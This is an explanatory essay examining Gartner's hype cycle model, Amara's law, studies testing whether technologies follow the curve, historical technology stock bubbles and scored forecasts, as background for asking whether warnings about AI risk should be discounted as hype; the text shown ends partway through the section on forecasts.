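# Technology Hype Cycles and Whether AI Risk Claims Should Be Discounted for Hype

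## The hype cycle and the argument built on it

A hype cycle is a pattern in which expectations of a new technology rise sharply, collapse, and then recover as the technology matures. The term comes from Gartner, an American technology research and advisory firm, whose analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the model in 1995. Hype means promotion that raises expectations beyond what present evidence supports, so anyone who calls a claim hype has to show that it goes beyond the evidence. People outside consulting have long treated the model as general wisdom about inventions. Many now apply it to artificial intelligence, both to companies' promises about AI and to warnings that it could do serious harm.

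The argument for marking down the warnings runs in four steps:

1. Technologies that attract heavy promotion usually disappoint.
2. Promoters are overselling AI in the same way.
3. Warnings about the dangers of AI are part of the overselling.
4. So a sensible person should discount the warnings.

Each step of the argument can be wrong even if the others are right. A hyped technology may arrive ten years late and still change a good deal. AI companies may inflate their revenue forecasts but describe accurately what their systems can do. A warning may come from someone with nothing to sell. Even someone who accepts all the premises still has to decide how large the discount should be, since a danger half as likely as its loudest advocates think may well deserve precautions.

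### Gartner's chart

In 1992 Howard Fosdick published a magazine article with a graph in which publicity for an innovation peaks well before the innovation becomes useful to a company's computing department. Fenn adapted that graph for a 1995 report, according to the cryptocurrency critic David Gerard. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes in detail the model's five phases and the signs that mark each one.

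The cycle begins with a technology trigger, which may be a breakthrough, a public demonstration or even a press release that draws attention to something nobody can yet buy. On the way up to the peak of inflated expectations, journalists speculate about what the technology will do to business and society, and the first products appear, expensive and awkward to use. Linden and Fenn's example is the Bluetooth headset, which cost $200 in 2002, although they expected its chip to eventually cost about $5. At the peak, many start-ups enter the market, and large companies take an interest but mostly do not act yet. Then the faults of the first products become plain and press coverage turns negative.

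In the trough of disillusionment, some early trials fail in public, coverage shrinks to a few cautionary tales, and vendors merge or go out of business. The surviving vendors fix their products, and a few early users find some benefit. The slope of enlightenment begins with adoption still well below 5 per cent of the potential market, and adoption rises with second- and third-generation products. At roughly 30 per cent, the technology enters the plateau of productivity, where products work out of the box and mainstream buyers adopt them.

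The 2003 chart plots visibility, or how much people talk about a technology, against maturity, or how far it has developed. Gartner later relabelled the vertical axis. Mark Raskino, who wrote a book on the model with Fenn, told The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that the analysts came to regard visibility as a symptom and settled on "expectations", meaning people's belief in a technology's future value. The height of the line does not measure what a technology can do in either version. Analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus, relying mostly on the amount of hype in the early phases and more on performance and adoption in the later ones.

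*Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a paper on an earlier wave of AI research, explains the hype cycle's odd shape as the sum of two simpler curves. One is a wave of excitement that rises and dies away. The other is an S-shaped curve of technical maturity, which starts slowly, steepens and levels off. The trough falls after the excitement has faded and before the technology has matured, so the recovery depends wholly on the S-curve. If a technology never matures, the combined curve falls with the excitement and stays down.

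Gartner also estimates how long each technology will take to reach the plateau. Linden and Fenn put this at five to eight years for an ordinary technology. They classed text messaging as "fast-track", a type that takes two to four years and can skip the peak and trough, while e-mail and the internet had a "long fuse" of one or two decades. Gartner's later statements differ on what is typical. Raskino spoke of ten to thirty years, but a note accompanying Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) describes three to five as common. This wide range makes it hard to date a slump or a recovery from the chart.

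Gartner's Linden and Fenn already suspected in 2003 that AI drew more excitement than it had earned. They listed it among the long-fuse technologies, with a science-fiction appeal far ahead of its real abilities, and also among the "phoenix" technologies, which keep cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment. Expert systems, the rule-following programs that companies had promoted heavily in the 1980s, had shrunk into niches by then, though Linden and Fenn allowed that they might come back.

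The chart is a tool for people deciding whether to invest in a technology. A Gartner analyst told WHYY's *Believe the hype* that most purchasers of the full report, then priced at $7,500, were entrepreneurs, large companies and perhaps hedge funds. Linden and Fenn advise these readers equally against investing in a technology just because it is hyped and against ignoring one just because it has fallen short of early hopes. Gartner now promises to save clients from "adopting something too early, giving up too soon, adopting too late" and holding on too long. Linden and Fenn call the cycle a measurement of risk, but they mean the risk that a company spends money on something it does not yet understand, not the risk of harm to others.

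### Speech recognition on the curve

Speech recognition, software that turns spoken words into text, was on the first hype cycle chart. In 1995 the "information superhighway" stood near the peak and virtual reality was heading for the trough, as Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) notes, while speech recognition seemed to be past both stages. In Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany lists it among technologies that people thought were "almost baked" but that took decades longer. Its limits were already clear to users. Eliot Spindel, who learned to program after an accident left him quadriplegic, told WHYY that the first versions made him leave a gap after every word.

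Researchers building the technology were more pessimistic than Gartner's chart. At a 1997 workshop, 81 attendees estimated the year in which each of twelve developments would happen. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports that the answers were so negative that the organisers, with the funding agencies in mind, decided not to publish them. They were not published until 2005. One of the twelve developments was more than half of new PCs having dictation software. The median estimate for this was 2000 when attendees were asked in 1997, 2010 in 2003 and 2015 in 2009. Gartner had also changed its placement of speech recognition by 2003, when Linden and Fenn put its use in call centres on the slope of enlightenment and its use on the desktop in the trough.

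*The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) attributes speech recognition's gains in the 2010s to very large sets of transcribed recordings, faster graphics processors and better learning algorithms. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore, Li and Liao, 2016) dates speech technology's arrival in the mainstream to 2011, when Apple released its voice assistant Siri. Gartner's 2014 chart gave speech recognition less than two years to mainstream adoption (New Electronics, *20 years of the Hype Cycle*, 2014). Four years later, on a separate chart for office technology, Gartner (2018) again forecast that it would reach the plateau "within the next two years". By 2020, machines made fewer errors than professional transcribers on two standard tests, though people still understood speech better in most real settings (Hannun, 2021).

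Talking to computers took about fifteen years to become routine after the 1995 chart, so anyone who concluded from the chart that this was about to happen was wrong for that long. Writing the technology off during the desktop trough in 2003 would have been a more lasting mistake.

### Amara's law

Amara's law, a saying in the technology business, holds that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, finds the occasion unclear and reports that colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider printed a similar maxim in 1965, about what people can do in one year compared with five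 or ten.

The usual explanation for why people overestimate a technology's short-run effects is that inventors see what a device can do in the laboratory and overlook purchasing departments, training, incompatible equipment and staff who like their old routines. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives the example of MP3 compression, which made it easy to send music over networks years before record companies had licences, prices or shops to match. People underestimate the long-run effects because changes accumulate. Over two decades, many firms added payment systems, phones and subscriptions, which together reorganised the music business in a way nobody had planned at the start.

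Hannun's second explanation is that forecasters extrapolate in straight lines, while some technologies grow exponentially. Suppose a technology's usefulness starts at 1 and doubles every year, while an enthusiast expects it to gain 10 points a year. After three years, the enthusiast's forecast is 31 and the actual usefulness is 8. After six years the two are about level, at 61 and 64. After ten, the forecast is 101 and the actual usefulness is 1,024. The same forecast looks like hype in year three and far too cautious in year ten. This explanation holds only where progress compounds, and Hannun declined to promise that for speech recognition in the 2020s.

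Amara's law and the hype cycle therefore both predict eventual success as well as disappointment. People who cite either as a reason to ignore AI leave out the predicted success, while promoters rely on it. Gerard describes Bitcoin advocates who cite the curve in every slump as proof that triumph comes next, even though they have no evidence of a recovery at that point. Some technologies do fail. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose main complaint is that hype misleads people about speed, points out that every company formed to commercialise Hyperloop, a plan for passenger pods in low-pressure tubes, has shut down. Whether most technologies follow the curve is a factual question that people have tested.

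### Capability, adoption and risk

The four-step argument moves between different kinds of claims. A capability claim is about what an AI system can do, or will be able to do by some date. An adoption claim is about how widely people will use a technology or how much money it will make. A risk claim is that a technology could cause serious harm. The speech researchers' surveys contain one of each, and Moore and Marxer give the median year that respondents expected.

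| Claim | Kind | 1997 survey | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition is as accurate as an average human transcriber | Capability | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Mobile speech applications bring in $10 billion | Adoption | not asked | not asked | 2020 | 2025 | 2028 |
| A court throws out a voice recording because nobody can prove whether a person or a computer spoke | Risk | 2020 | 2020 | 2025 | 2035 | 2025 |

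Between 2015 and 2021, respondents moved their forecast for the courtroom case ten years earlier and their forecast for the revenue milestone three years later, and left their forecast for human-level transcription unchanged. Only 21 people answered in 2021, so the exact years deserve little weight. But the answers show that one research community grew more confident of a harm while growing less confident of the revenue.

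The warnings people most want to discount are about larger-scale harms, for instance that AI could help someone make a biological weapon or that people could lose control of it. These warnings depend much more on claims about capability than on claims about adoption, because a system has to be able to do the harmful thing but need not be popular or profitable. A collapse in AI companies' revenue would directly refute a sales forecast, but it would affect the weapon warning only indirectly, by reducing the money for further development.

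### Discounts and base rates

A hype discount means believing a claim less, or expecting it to come true later, because it comes from promoters or from a climate of excitement. Suppose a company announces that its AI will do all of an accountant's work by 2028, and a reader would give that a 60 per cent chance before any discount. The reader could cut the figure to 30 per cent, or keep the 60 per cent and move the date to 2035. In 1995, people would have judged speech recognition more accurately by moving the expected date back than by lowering the probability that it would ever work.

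People often choose the size of a discount by starting from a base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases. Raskino, for example, told The Irish Times that about 40 per cent of the innovations Gartner tracks eventually reach the plateau, and the rest get stuck somewhere along the curve. Someone who knew only that a technology had appeared on a Gartner chart could start with a 40 per cent chance that it would reach the plateau and adjust as evidence came in. The size of each adjustment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

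The difficulty is choosing which cases to count, a set statisticians call the reference class. Gartner's 40 per cent is the share of technologies that went on to find a mainstream market, so it can serve as a base rate for claims about adoption. Discounting a warning requires the share of past warnings that came true.

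## Do technologies follow the curve?

Gartner says that most technologies follow the curve. Linden and Fenn wrote in 2003 that most "will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, because technologies differ but the people reacting to them stay much the same. Gartner (2024) still maintains that most innovations pass from inflated expectations through disillusionment to mainstream adoption. If that is true, anyone who can place AI on the curve knows roughly what happens next, and the first step of the argument for discounting AI warnings holds. Researchers have tested the claim by counting technologies on Gartner's charts and by comparing the charts with other records, such as news coverage.

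### Counting the technologies on the charts

In November 2016 Michael Mullany could find no useful retrospective of Gartner's charts, so he decided to write one, as he explains in Machine Learning Times. He reviewed two decades of the yearly chart for emerging technologies, which had included more than 200 technologies. His firm, Icon Ventures, says on its website that Gartner's predictions have held up "not that well." He found that only a handful of technologies, including cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink, went from early promise to mainstream use roughly along the curve. More than 50 appeared on the chart in only one year. Of those that Gartner tracked for several years, about a fifth became obsolete before they found a mainstream market.

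Mullany concluded, in a passage Gerard quotes, that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle." He thinks technologies seem to follow it because people unconsciously improve their memory of what they predicted, and because they remember the technologies that succeeded, which are all around them, much better than the ones that failed.

The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

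Together, these two estimates suggest that roughly 20 of every 100 technologies complete the cycle. If those 20 are the four in ten that climb out of the trough, then about 50 fell into it and 30 stayed there. The other 50 never crashed, either because they spread steadily or because they faded without much excitement. Raskino's estimate that about 40 per cent of the innovations Gartner tracks reach the plateau would then mean that around half of the successful ones got there without a slump. These figures are imprecise and all depend on Gartner's own placements, but the true share would have to be more than twice The Economist's estimate for "most technologies" to be correct.

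The individual examples are less reliable than the totals. Mullany and The Economist analyzed the same charts but disagreed about cloud computing and 3D printing. Mullany counted both among the few technologies that followed the curve. The Economist lists cloud computing, along with solar power and social media, as a technology that spread without a bust, and 3D printing as one that crashed and has not meaningfully recovered. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that the data are "vibe-based" and that it is hard to say anything definitive about them.

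In Gartner's favour, a technology can leave the chart without having failed. Linden and Fenn describe several ways this happens. Push technology, which sends information to users without their asking for it, stopped being a separate category because developers built it into other products. Grid computing, the pooling of many machines for one job, split into commercial and scientific versions. Machine learning and a set of statistical methods merged into data mining. Counting every disappearance as a failure therefore overstates the number of failures, but not the number of technologies that missed the full cycle, because a technology that turned into something else partway along the curve did not complete it either.

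In a larger study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (2020), Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen analysed 151 technologies using Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites this study as having demonstrated that most of the technologies move through all five stages. But Kaivo-Oja and colleagues describe calculating six indexes to rank the technologies, and the result they report is a top ten led by augmented reality. Such a ranking can show which technologies did well on Gartner's charts, but not how many of them peaked, slumped and recovered.

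### Comparing the charts with other records

Mullany and The Economist took Gartner's placements as given. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, checked whether the placements were right. They combined Gartner's reports on the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009, followed the 46 technologies in them, and tested three more closely: tidal power, solar panels and integrated gasification combined cycle (IGCC), which turns coal into gas before burning it to generate electricity. For each of the three, they counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure user interest.

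After comparing the results with Gartner's procedure, they wrote that they "must strongly criticize" it. They urged Gartner to adopt an explicit mathematical model so that its analysts could calculate a technology's position instead of agreeing on one. Their test is limited, since three technologies out of 46, all from one sector, cannot show how common the full cycle is. Seven years is also a short time in the life of a power technology, so a mismatch over that period is better evidence against Gartner's placements than against the long-run shape of the curve.

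In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found what they call "incongruences" with Gartner's reports. They proposed that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, rather than concluding that hype is imaginary. They left open whether to keep Gartner's version. Because Steinert worked on both studies, they are slightly weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

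Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues at the University of Pretoria reviewed the literature on the model in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* (2025) and found that academics think less of the hype cycle than people in industry do. The faults they list include weak methods, poor information gathering and the oversimplification of complex events, though they also credit the model with some benefits. They mainly recommend that someone produce and test a mathematical version of the model, which is close to what Steinert and Leifer had asked for fifteen years earlier.

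### Hypes that researchers did find

Other researchers studied single technologies in detail and did find a peak followed by a fall. A well-documented case is the stationary fuel cell, a device installed in one place, such as a basement, to generate electricity from a fuel like hydrogen. In 2001 the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung printed 120 articles on fuel cells, compared with 170 on the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997. Expectations then dropped sharply, but work continued almost as before because people still believed in the larger goals that fuel cells were meant to serve. By then the field also had established institutions, including regular conference series, that kept it going.

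In *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (2012), Konrad, Markard and colleagues followed different kinds of organisations through the same episode and found that some were more sensitive than others to swings in expectations. A collapse in press attention was so a poor guide to what engineers and companies were doing.

Studies of transport technologies also found hype. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) describes an analysis by Alkemade and Suurs of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which showed signs of a hype cycle in all three fuels examined. It also cites Seung-Pyo Jun, who used web searches about hybrid cars to trace users' interest, as confirming that hype cycles occur.

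Hypes do not all have the same shape, though. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compares hybrid cars, which use ordinary petrol stations, with fuel-cell cars, which need a new network of hydrogen stations. When an innovation depends on new infrastructure, the people behind it have a strong incentive to raise expectations, because others have to invest before the product is of any use. The paper therefore suggests that the shape of the hype cycle depends on the technology's complexity. Researchers compared the hypes over internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors partly because no theory explained why the shape varies between fields.

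These case studies show that hype happens and that some technologies survive the disappointment. They cannot show how often either happens, because researchers tend to choose technologies that attracted a lot of excitement. Someone who studies fuel cells because newspapers were full of them is bound to find a peak. The counts of Gartner's charts have less of this problem, although they cover only technologies that Gartner's analysts had already noticed.

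### The curve as a sum of two curves

The mathematical version that critics keep asking for would start from the two curves that produce the hype cycle's shape, a bell-shaped wave of excitement and an S-shaped curve of maturity. A standard way to write their sum is:

H(t) = A · exp(−(t − p)² / 2w²) + B / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

H(t) is the height of the hype cycle in year t. The first term is the bell, where A is its height, p is the year of peak excitement, and w is its width, which sets how long the excitement lasts. The second term is the S-curve, where B is the level at which it settles, k is how steeply it climbs, and m is the year it gets halfway up.

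Suppose the bell has a height of 1, peaks in year 2 and has a width of 1, while the S-curve has a height of 0.8 and a steepness of 1. By year 5 the bell has fallen to exp(−4.5), or about 0.01. If a technology's S-curve has its midpoint in year 8, it has reached only 0.8 / (1 + e³), or about 0.04, by year 5, so the total is in a deep trough at 0.05. If the midpoint is in year 1, the S-curve has already reached 0.79 and the total is 0.80. The table follows both technologies, along with one that never matures, for which the S-curve's height, B, is zero.

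| Year | Matures early (midpoint year 1) | Matures late (midpoint year 8) | Never matures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

A technology that matures early still has a peak, and its users may still feel let down when the excitement fades. But its curve then falls almost directly to its final level and stays there, so there is almost no trough.

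The other two columns are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the curve as a forecast. They match to two decimal places through year 3. They differ by 0.01 in year 4 and by 0.04 in year 5, on a scale where peak excitement is 1, and nobody measures public excitement finely enough to detect these gaps. Yet by year 12 one of these technologies is in general use and the other is dead. In year 4, someone could predict a recovery only by already knowing that the technology will mature, and roughly when, and the curve shows neither.

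The formula has six adjustable numbers, so it can fit very different histories. Setting the bell's height near zero gives a steady rise with no bust, which is how The Economist describes cloud computing. Setting the S-curve's height to zero gives a fad. Because the numbers can be chosen after the event to match nearly any history, a good match is little evidence that the model is right.

Gartner could use the model to make a real forecast by fixing the numbers beforehand. For example, an analyst who published the late-maturing column in year 2 would be predicting a total of about 0.05 in year 5 and 0.40 in year 8. A measured value of 0.5 in year 5 would show that the forecast was wrong. The analyst would also have to say in advance how to measure the total.

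In *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, Campani and Vaglio (2014) use the number of scientific papers published on a subject each year as the bell and the number of patents as the S-curve. They assume that inventors draw on all the scientific knowledge accumulated so far, so the patent curve is a running total of the paper curve, moved a few years later. A single growth rate governs both curves, which leaves less room for adjustment.

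Campani and Vaglio tested the model on more than 8,000 papers and around 20,000 patents about organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), which manufacturers use in thin displays. Research took off in 1990 and patenting in 1995. Papers peaked and then declined, while patents levelled off. The overall trends fitted the model reasonably well, but the combined curve had no trough. Campani and Vaglio explain that the trough disappears when the delay between research and patenting is short, as it was for OLEDs. They report the same peak in papers and levelling of patents in several other fields, with delays of four to six years.

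The test is better than most because other people can recount the papers and patents. It supports the two component curves more than the hype cycle itself, whose best-known feature was missing from the main example. Because papers and patents have no common unit, Campani and Vaglio scaled the peak in papers to 1 and the highest number of patents to 0.5, copying the proportions of Gartner's drawing. That choice partly determines how deep a trough looks and how far the curve recovers.

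*Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019) uses a different kind of model to explain why excitement collapses so quickly. In the model, each item of information about a new technology enters a shared pool as good news, and a limited number of experts examine the items one at a time, oldest first. If an item has waited less than a certain time, the expert puts it back as good news. If it has waited longer, its drawbacks have had time to emerge, and the expert throws it out.

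In the model, expectations correspond to the number of items in the pool. At first nothing leaves, so the pool grows, and as it grows the items wait longer. Eventually a whole batch passes the limit at about the same time, and the experts throw the items out one after another, so the pool empties quickly. The crash comes entirely from the time people need to discover faults, not from lying or panic.

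The model plausibly explains how a peak and a trough can arise, but it does not show that most technologies have them. Hashemi and colleagues deliberately modelled only how people react to a technology and left out the technology's own progress, so the model does not cover whether a technology recovers after the trough.

### Faults in the measurements

The first difficulty in testing the curve is measuring expectations. Most researchers count news articles, web searches or patents because these are easy to count, but attention can rise while expectations fall. A fatal accident involving a self-driving car, for example, would increase the number of articles about self-driving cars while lowering what people expect of them. Shi and Herniman criticise the hype cycle for being equivocal about whether it tracks attention or expectations. Gartner relabelled its vertical axis from visibility to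 expectations, but its analysts judge a technology's position from stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries, according to The Irish Times. These three measures can easily move in different directions.

Different groups also become excited at different times. Early adopters follow technical publications and later adopters follow the mainstream press, so excitement about a technology may already be fading among engineers when newspapers begin covering it. A single curve for "expectations" averages these groups or, more likely, reflects whichever one the analyst hears from.

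The hype cycle curve also changes what it measures halfway along, from media speculation to performance and adoption. A dip between the two may therefore come from that switch, even if expectations never fell and recovered. Heights are hard to compare across technologies too, because Linden and Fenn scale each technology's curve to its own importance. In their example, a specialised kind of wireless network at its peak may still attract less attention than video on demand.

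Gartner publishes about 100 hype cycles a year covering some 1,900 technologies, according to Hashemi and colleagues. Its analysts place the technologies by consensus, so outsiders have no formula they could use to reproduce the placements. Analysts who expect a trough after every peak may also see one sooner than they otherwise would. This would make Gartner's charts fit the theory better than the technologies themselves do, and if anything it would raise The Economist's estimate of how many complete the cycle.

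The charts also sometimes omit a technology's early stages. Gerard points out that the smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without Gartner ever having shown it at the peak. Failed technologies tend to disappear from later editions. Of the 50 technologies in the earlier example that fell into the trough, 30 would disappear and 20 would go on to the slope and plateau. A reader who looked only at the right-hand side of a recent chart would see those 20 and could conclude that every technology recovers. Gerard notes that by 2018 Gartner had a label for innovations it expected to become "obsolete before plateau", but he thinks this still underplays technologies that are almost entirely hype.

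Finally, the phases are much easier to identify afterwards. A decline counts as a trough only if a recovery follows, and until then it can look identical to a permanent failure. The peak is also hard to spot. Hashemi and colleagues tried to detect the start of a collapse as early as possible and found they had to balance speed against false alarms. Reacting to every small dip means announcing many collapses that never happen, while waiting for certainty means detecting a real one too late to act.

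*Semantic Web and Software Agents*, by Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, puts 16 published illustrations of AI's ups and downs on a common scale from −10 to +10. The illustrations generally show 1995 to 2010 as an "AI winter", a period of low funding and interest. But research on the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by reasoning programs, boomed between 2000 and 2010. The illustrations don't show this boom, which may be because librarians and computing bodies classify the research under the web and not under AI. The paper argues that AI is a changing collection of techniques, each with its own rises and falls, and notes that neural networks went through several cycles before their breakthrough in the 2010s. Placing "AI" at one point on one curve therefore requires choosing which technique to follow.

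Linden and Fenn's own exceptions make the model even harder to refute. Besides the fast-track and phoenix technologies, they allow for a second small peak on the way up. They also describe "ghost" technologies, which work but interest too few users, and which may spend a long time in the trough before becoming obsolete or returning inside another product. A rival may also make a technology extinct before it reaches the plateau. All of these things do happen, but a model that allows for all of them rules out very little.

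### Gartner's defence

The best reply to these criticisms is that Gartner sells the chart as a guide to when companies should adopt a technology, and it can be useful for this even if not every technology follows the curve. Linden and Fenn call the chart "a useful educational tool" and recommend other methods, such as scorecards, for ranking technologies. They advise even the most adventurous companies to adopt a technology before the trough only if it is strategically important to them.

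Much of this advice doesn't depend on the curve, so it holds up even if The Economist is right that only a fifth of technologies complete the cycle. Early products tend to be expensive and awkward, and many of their makers fail, so a company usually has good reason to let others go first. Linden and Fenn's warning against following the mood of the press, in either direction, is also sound.

The advice to look again during the trough is harder to defend. If six in ten technologies never come out of it, a company that bought every technology in its trough would pick more failures than successes. Linden and Fenn more carefully advise planners to start looking when solid products and real experience of using them begin to appear. The products then justify the purchase, and the technology's position on the chart adds little.

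A direct test of the defence would compare how much money companies waste when they time their purchases by the chart with how much similar companies waste when they do not. The studies described here examined the curve and Gartner's placements instead, so the main evidence that the chart helps purchasers is its popularity with them. This is some evidence, since clients who found the chart useless would presumably stop paying for it, but clients may also value it as a shared vocabulary or as cover for a decision they have already made.

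Even a successful defence on these terms would be of little help in discounting warnings about AI. A company can wait for the excitement to pass and buy the technology later, losing at most some time and an early advantage. Warnings about AI, however, depend mostly on capability. The formula represents capability with the S-curve and excitement with the bell, which can shrink to nothing while the S-curve keeps rising.

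## What became of heavily promoted technologies

Most technologies do not follow the hype cycle, but heavy promotion could still be a sign that a technology will disappoint, which is all the first step of the argument for discounting AI warnings requires. Testing this over a long period takes a measure of excitement older than Gartner's charts, and the most convenient one is the share price. When people believe a grand promise about a new technology, they bid up the shares of the companies selling it, and when they stop believing it, the price collapses. A collapse hurts shareholders, but the company and the technology may survive it.

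### Losing money on a technology that succeeded

In February 2000 investors valued eToys, an American online toy shop, at $7.7 billion, about a third more than the Toys "R" Us chain. eToys had taken in $30 million in 1999, as much as Toys "R" Us took in in a day. eToys closed in March 2001. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), a history of speculation in new technologies, cite it as an example of a company that deliberately lost money to grow fast. Its chief executive had correctly predicted that people would buy toys online, but they bought them mostly from other companies. Toys "R" Us later went bankrupt too, which Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute to competition from general retailers such as Walmart and Amazon.

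The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, stood at 1,005 on the day the browser company Netscape went public in August 1995. It peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 by September 2002, wiping out $4.4 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, the index did not regain its peak until January 2018, almost 18 years later, though the internet had become part of daily life in the meantime.

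Radio investors had the same experience seventy years earlier. A share in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading radio manufacturer and broadcaster, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. The price did not recover until the 1960s, when RCA was making most of its money from television. Britain's Railway Mania of the mid-nineteenth century was several times larger than the dot-com bubble relative to the economy, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch.

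A crash of this kind can even follow from a technology's success. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* describes a model in which nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be. While only a few firms depend on it, investors can spread that risk by holding other shares. Once the whole economy adopts it, they can no longer avoid the risk, so they pay less for shares. The model's predictions fitted what happened as railways spread in America from 1830 to 1861 and as the internet spread from 1992 to 2005. In both periods the "bubble" was visible only afterwards.

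Society may benefit even when investors lose money on a heavily promoted technology. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, argues that most of the benefit of an innovation goes to people other than the innovator, so investors normally put too little money into new ideas. Manias make up part of the shortfall by drawing capital into fashionable technologies, at the expense of the last buyers.

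### Which technologies had bubbles

Goldfarb and Kirsch thought earlier histories were fundamentally flawed because they studied only bubbles. They compare this to studying the diets of horses that won the Triple Crown. Finding that the winners ate mostly oats shows nothing until someone checks what the losers ate. So they started with a list of 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, which economists had compiled to study long waves in economic growth. They then read old newspapers and reconstructed share prices to see which innovations had set off a bubble.

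They call a large rise and fall in prices a boom and bust, and count it as a bubble only if many inexperienced investors also joined in and a recognisable story about the technology was going around. They found a boom and bust in radio, and milder ones in television and the telephone. They found no speculation in insulin, despite its dramatic effect on children's health, and no boom and bust in polyester or the laser.

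Four conditions made a bubble more likely. The first was uncertainty about how anyone would make money. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the profits from radio would go to broadcasters, makers of radio sets or makers of broadcasting equipment, so investors could bet on all of them. The second was that people could buy shares in companies that depended on the one technology, which investors call pure plays. The third was a story that led investors to share the same beliefs. Airlines and aircraft companies made 127 share offerings after Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927. The fourth was a supply of inexperienced investors. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10 per cent of all venture investments in the early 1990s and 40 per cent in 2000.

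Goldfarb and Kirsch's best example is Charles Brush's electric arc lamp, which led to a bubble in London but not in Cleveland, Ohio. In April 1879 Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve of the lamps, to great excitement. Rich local businessmen financed his company and mostly held on to their shares. In 1882 a company formed to sell the lamps in Britain offered its shares in London, where commissions were low and buyers had two weeks to pay, so people could bet money they did not have. British electrical companies registered £9 million of capital in the first five months of that year, and in mid-May the British Brush company lost £600,000 of its value in three days.

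The London crash delayed electric lighting. Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that slowed its spread, and London had little electric light well into the 1890s, while Paris and New York were lit by electricity. The cities used the same lamps, so the bubble reflected who could buy shares and how easily, and had little to do with the quality of the invention.

Goldfarb and Kirsch then applied the four conditions to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery. They claim only that the conditions make a bubble more likely, and they discuss technologies where they would have expected a bubble but none occurred. Their university's press release, *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), makes the stronger claim that the conditions separated wild speculation from reasonable risk-taking "in every instance".

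*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) statistically tested the share prices of firms behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, and found bubbles in 73 per cent of cases. The bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, more visible to the public, or able to support other products, as the smartphone did with apps. From the start of the bubble to its end, the firms' shares still beat the market, so investors who bought early and held on did well, though those who bought near the top did not.

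Economists generally call an innovation "major" because it turned out to matter. Goldfarb and Kirsch's list includes some less successful inventions, such as the hovercraft, but most of the technologies on both lists came into wide use. Sorescu and colleagues' figure is therefore roughly the share of successful technologies that went through a bubble. On that evidence, a bubble in AI shares would be no reason to expect AI to fail, since most of the great successes had one too. Without knowing how many failures also had bubbles, we could not treat one as a reason to expect success either.

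### Scored forecasts

Written forecasts are better evidence than share prices of what people believed technologies would do, because share prices reflect what investors believed about profits. Researchers have checked the accuracy of several sets of forecasts.

In 1967 the American strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true down to "What were they thinking?" About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The best forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

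Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups, including computers and communication, health, materials, defence, aerospace and transport. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but no other group did better than 50 per cent. If the groups were equal in size, the other eight averaged about 41 per cent.

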